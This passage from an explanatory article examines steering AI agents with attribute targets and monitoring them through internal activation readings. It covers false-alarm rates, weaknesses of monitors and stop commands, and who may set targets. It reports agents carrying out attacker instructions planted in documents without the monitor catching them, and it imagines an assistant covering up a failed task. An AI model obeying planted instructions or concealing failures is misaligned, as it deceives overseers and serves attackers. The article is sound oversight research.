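Two stronger models without this extra training, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, received the concept in an ordinary prompt and kept only 26% and 19% against revised wording. Much of the resistance to that attack therefore seems to come from training on steered conversations, which Pythia also had. The separate channel matters more against the stronger attackers. A smaller experiment isolates the channel's effect better, because both models had about 400 million parameters and the same data and training recipe.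 After the attacks, the model with the channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for concept strength, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

Resistance came with lower capability. Mancelle-3B answered 35% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and solved 14% of programming problems, compared with 57% and 69% for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen had far more training text, so the channel isn't the only reason for the gap, but Mancelle-3B is too weak to deploy as an assistant today. Castillo and colleagues reused a small dataset many times, and they estimate that labelling enough fresh text would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining run.

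The channel also protects only against attacks made through text. Attacks that write directly into the network's internal signals weakened Mancelle-3B's steering about as much as other methods. The tests also measure only whether a wanted concept stays in the answer. An overseer more often wants to keep something out, such as deception, and success at keeping a concept in doesn't show that steering can do this.

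An agent's own reward can also favor behavior that conflicts with a target. Policy shaping overcame this in the text games, but the agents lost most of their skill.

### Reading an agent's internal signals

To check whether a target held, an operator can compare it with a measurement. If the requested softness is 0.9 and the attribute model reads 0.6, something has gone wrong. The same idea works on a language model's internal signals. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, are the best-known example. As Lambert explains, a program starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and finds the same kind of direction that activation steering adds. Used as a gauge, this direction gives a reading of how far the current activations h lie along the direction v:

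reading = (h · v) / |v|

In the earlier example with two activations, the direction for humour was (0.6, −0.2), with length 0.63. The average humorous answer, at (0.9, 0.4), has a reading of 0.46 / 0.63 = 0.73, and the average serious one, at (0.3, 0.6), has a reading of 0.09. A reading of 0.6 during a funeral speech might be worth checking.

According to *Nautilus Compass*, such readings can track traits like sycophancy while a model runs and predict how further training will shift them. Like activation steering, the readings require access to the model's internals.

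*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extended the approach to seven traits and followed them as models trained on new data. One direction explained most of the movement, with harmlessness and helpfulness at one end and power-seeking at the other. Readings of all seven traits would therefore give an operator much less information than seven independent measurements.

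*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this monitor distinguished harmful from harmless training data almost perfectly, including on kinds of data that were new to it. But it gave little early warning, because it detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably misaligned. The paper also objects that neither this monitor nor persona vectors came with a null test, which would show how often a method reports a change when nothing has changed.

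### When most alarms are false

A null test matters because harmful acts are usually rare. Suppose one act in 1,000 is harmful, and a gauge catches 95% of harmful acts but also raises an alarm for 2% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.045

Of 100,000 acts, 100 are harmful, and the gauge catches 95 of them. It also raises 1,998 false alarms, so if an operator halted the agent at every alarm, only about 4.5% of the halts would be justified.

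Such a gauge is still useful to someone with time to investigate. Reviewing 2,093 alarms at a minute each takes about 35 hours and finds 95 of the 100 harmful acts, whereas reading 100 acts chosen at random would have only a 10% chance of finding any. But the reviewer has to stay alert through roughly 20 false alarms for every real one, and five harmful acts never raise an alarm.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to keep steady. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to each flag 1% of a large collection of harmless prompts. On a second collection, the same settings flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose from 2% to 4%, only 2.3% of alarms would be correct.

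*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested internal gauges on agents that use tools. In one experiment, the agent read a document or message containing an attacker's instructions, and the gauge was used to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The gauge scored a harmful attempt higher than a harmless one about 92% of the time. Yet with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

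These results are compatible. If eight of 100 harmless attempts score above every harmful attempt and the other 92 score below every harmful attempt, the gauge ranks 92% of pairs correctly. But an operator who can tolerate only five false alarms must set the threshold among the top eight scores, so the gauge misses every harmful attempt.

Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion. The gauges did better on two simpler tasks, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting refusals. Using both internal signals and the visible text, they caught 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

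The more often a gauge checks a task, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of setting off the gauge (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). With 20 checks, the chance is 64%. An operator who reviews whole tasks therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate per task, which is much higher than the rate per check.

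Showing that the false-alarm rate is low takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer runs the gauge on m harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% is then at most 0.95<sup>m</sup>, so the developer needs 59 independent tasks to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. For a rate of 0.1%, which would make about half the alarms in the example correct, the developer needs nearly 3,000. In another of Gao's experiments, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, and the procedure did not set a threshold.

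A correct alarm can also add little if the model has already refused the request. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, every monitor flagged a larger share of the requests the model had refused than of those it had answered, although overseers need help with the answered ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared internal gauges with the model's own refusals and found that the gauges were no better when both had the same false-alarm rate. One gauge had flagged more than 70% of the disguised harmful requests that the model had answered, but only with a threshold set on plainly worded harmless prompts.

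### A gauge that also steers

An operator who steers with a direction and then reads the gauge along the same direction learns very little from the reading. For example, activations of (0.5, 0.5) give a humour reading of 0.32. Adding twice the humour direction changes them to (1.7, 0.1) and raises the reading by 1.26, to 1.58. The steering itself adds that 1.26, so the reading would rise by the same amount even if the answer contained no joke.

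An attribute model has a similar weakness when it is used both to select an agent's plans and to score the result, as in AlignDiff. A good score then shows that the steering worked as designed, but it doesn't prove to an overseer that the behaviour is safe.

Independent evidence has to come from a measure that was not used to steer the agent. For the household robot, that could be a microphone that records the footsteps. For a language model, it could be a second attribute model that is trained on other people's ratings and never used in the language model's training or in selection. Developers would have to avoid using this measure to improve the agent, because it would then no longer be independent. People should also inspect some behaviour that raised no alarm, since inspecting only the alarms would not reveal problems that failed to trigger one.

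### Who may set the targets

A control that can reduce a harmful property can often increase it. SteerLM's toxicity target raised measured toxicity as well as lowering it. In the paper's ethics statement, Dong and colleagues consider toxic output legitimate in games and safety testing, but expect malicious users to exploit the setting. They propose giving users control over only some attributes, unless a user can show an acceptable reason for needing more.

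Leaving an attribute out of a model stops overseers as well as users from setting it. SteerLM has no target for hate speech, so an operator can't explicitly hold it at 0. An overseer needs a model that has the attribute and an interface that stops ordinary users from changing its target.

SteerLM takes its targets as text in the prompt, so hiding a slider may not be enough. The software also has to prevent users from supplying a target line of their own. Mancelle-3B's separate channel makes that easier. Neither design stops someone who has the model's weights from changing its internal signals directly.

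OpenAI says that choosing a ChatGPT personality, such as Friendly or Cynical, doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. Characteristics such as warmth have separate settings that are similarly narrow. OpenAI tries to rule out side effects by defining less warmth as a more neutral tone with the same length and completeness.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override hard rules, such as those against helping with serious physical harm. Everything else is a default. The model may adjust tone and style to suit the context, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so a user who selects "More" for warmth hasn't asked for flattery. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the Spec in August 2026 and list no change to who can override what.

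These documents describe what OpenAI intends, but the company says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can have unintended effects. The personality settings are also weak by design. A request for serious replies in saved memory can override a playful personality, and instructions in the conversation can obscure it. That is sensible for style, where the latest request is probably what the user wants, but a safety setting would be worthless if the latest request could override it.

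### Targets and stop commands

Targets have advantages for oversight. A second person can read and question a softness target of 0.9. Anyone with permission can restore the old value in seconds, whereas undoing a training run takes far longer. The operator can also correct one property and let the agent keep working. But restoring the old value doesn't undo what the agent did under the new one, such as breaking a vase.

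A target may also change an agent's manner without changing its aims. An assistant that is covering up a failed task will still do so when its warmth is increased, but in a kinder tone. Even a target named honesty could mostly produce an honest tone if the people who rated the training examples mistook confidence for accuracy. To find out whether the agent is honest, an overseer has to check its statements against what it did.

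The readings can also be falsely reassuring. An operator who sees all ten close to their targets has less reason to keep watching the agent, but a hazard outside the ten attributes may not change any of them. None of these experiments tested whether people overseeing a misbehaving agent would catch the problem sooner with the readings than by watching the agent. AlignDiff's instructor and its 424 evaluators could see what the robot was doing, and no one had tried to deceive them.

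An operator can use a stop command without knowing which attribute is wrong or whether the hazard has a name, and can easily see whether the robot has stopped. Engineers can also build the stop outside the agent, so that it cuts power to the motors or withdraws access to accounts whatever the policy computes. If the stop is only a message that the agent has to read and obey, it has the same weaknesses as a written target.

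Setting AlignDiff's speed target to 0 may not stop a robot from walking, because 0 stands for the slowest clip in the dataset. AlignDiff also accepts conversational instructions, which it matches to the most similar sentence in a stored list. An operator who typed "stop" would get the attribute change linked to the closest sentence.

Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. A two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over, perhaps onto the person it was about to bump into, and an agent halted halfway through moving files may leave them in a worse state. With 21 false alarms for every real one, automatic stops would also make most agents useless. An alarm could instead lower the robot's speed target and call a person, who can press the stop button if the robot is doing something that no target describes.
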